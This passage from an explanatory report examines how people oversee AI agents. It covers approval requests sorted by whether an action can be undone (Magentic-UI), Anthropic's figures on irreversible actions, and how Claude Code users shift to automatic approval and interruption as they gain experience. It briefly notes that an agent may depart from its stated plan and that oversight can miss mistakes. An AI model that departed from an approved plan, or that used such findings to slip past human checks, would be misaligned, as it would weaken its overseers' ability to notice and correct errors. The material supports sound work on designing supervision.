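The couple can see in a plan that the agent intends to overwrite the file, and make a copy first. Feng and colleagues suggest that users could also carry out risky steps themselves, such as those involving passwords. But the agent may not follow the plan, so approval just before it acts is a more direct safeguard, and by then the agent can also name the exact file.

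Magentic-UI limits these requests by sorting actions according to whether the user could undo them:

| Developers' label | Example | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve it. |
| Possibly irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user. |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The agent goes ahead. |

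The middle row is the hardest, because a button marked "Save" might create a new workbook or replace an old one. The model can also misjudge what people care about. Half of the 12 participants thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Participants were more likely to want a say over payments, emails and subscriptions. Three also found it excessive to have to approve a change to the plan that they had requested. Four wanted an option besides yes and no, so they could tell the agent what to do instead.

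People can approve irreversible actions one at a time without constant interruptions if such actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt a hundred-action task less than once on average.

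Jobs vary widely around that average. An agent that answers customers' emails may take an irreversible action every few minutes, while one that edits copies of files may never take one. A language model judged each action from its immediate context, so it may have missed later consequences.

### How checking changes with experience

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, so the agent didn't have to ask before each action. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

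Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newer users approve actions one by one and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In only 5% did people interrupt to change the requirements.

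The figures fit this interpretation, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more intervention. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, leaving a more trusting group. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may have come from people learning how to turn this off. Now that terminal sessions start in auto mode, a new user's first sessions may look quite different.

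People who let an agent run freely also have more to keep track of now. Anthropic says in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents working in parallel, so the user no longer has a single series of actions to follow.

Anthropic advises against rules that would require people to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, although its customers' behaviour is consistent with it. It argues that what matters is whether people are in a position to notice trouble and intervene. But the interruption rate counts only the times people stepped in, not the mistakes they missed.

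Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where people can run tests on the result. Anthropic expects the move towards lighter supervision to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The couple can check a budget period without an accountant's expertise, but they have no automatic test that would fail if it were wrong, so even if they let the agent run without interruption, they still have to open January's sheet and check the dates.
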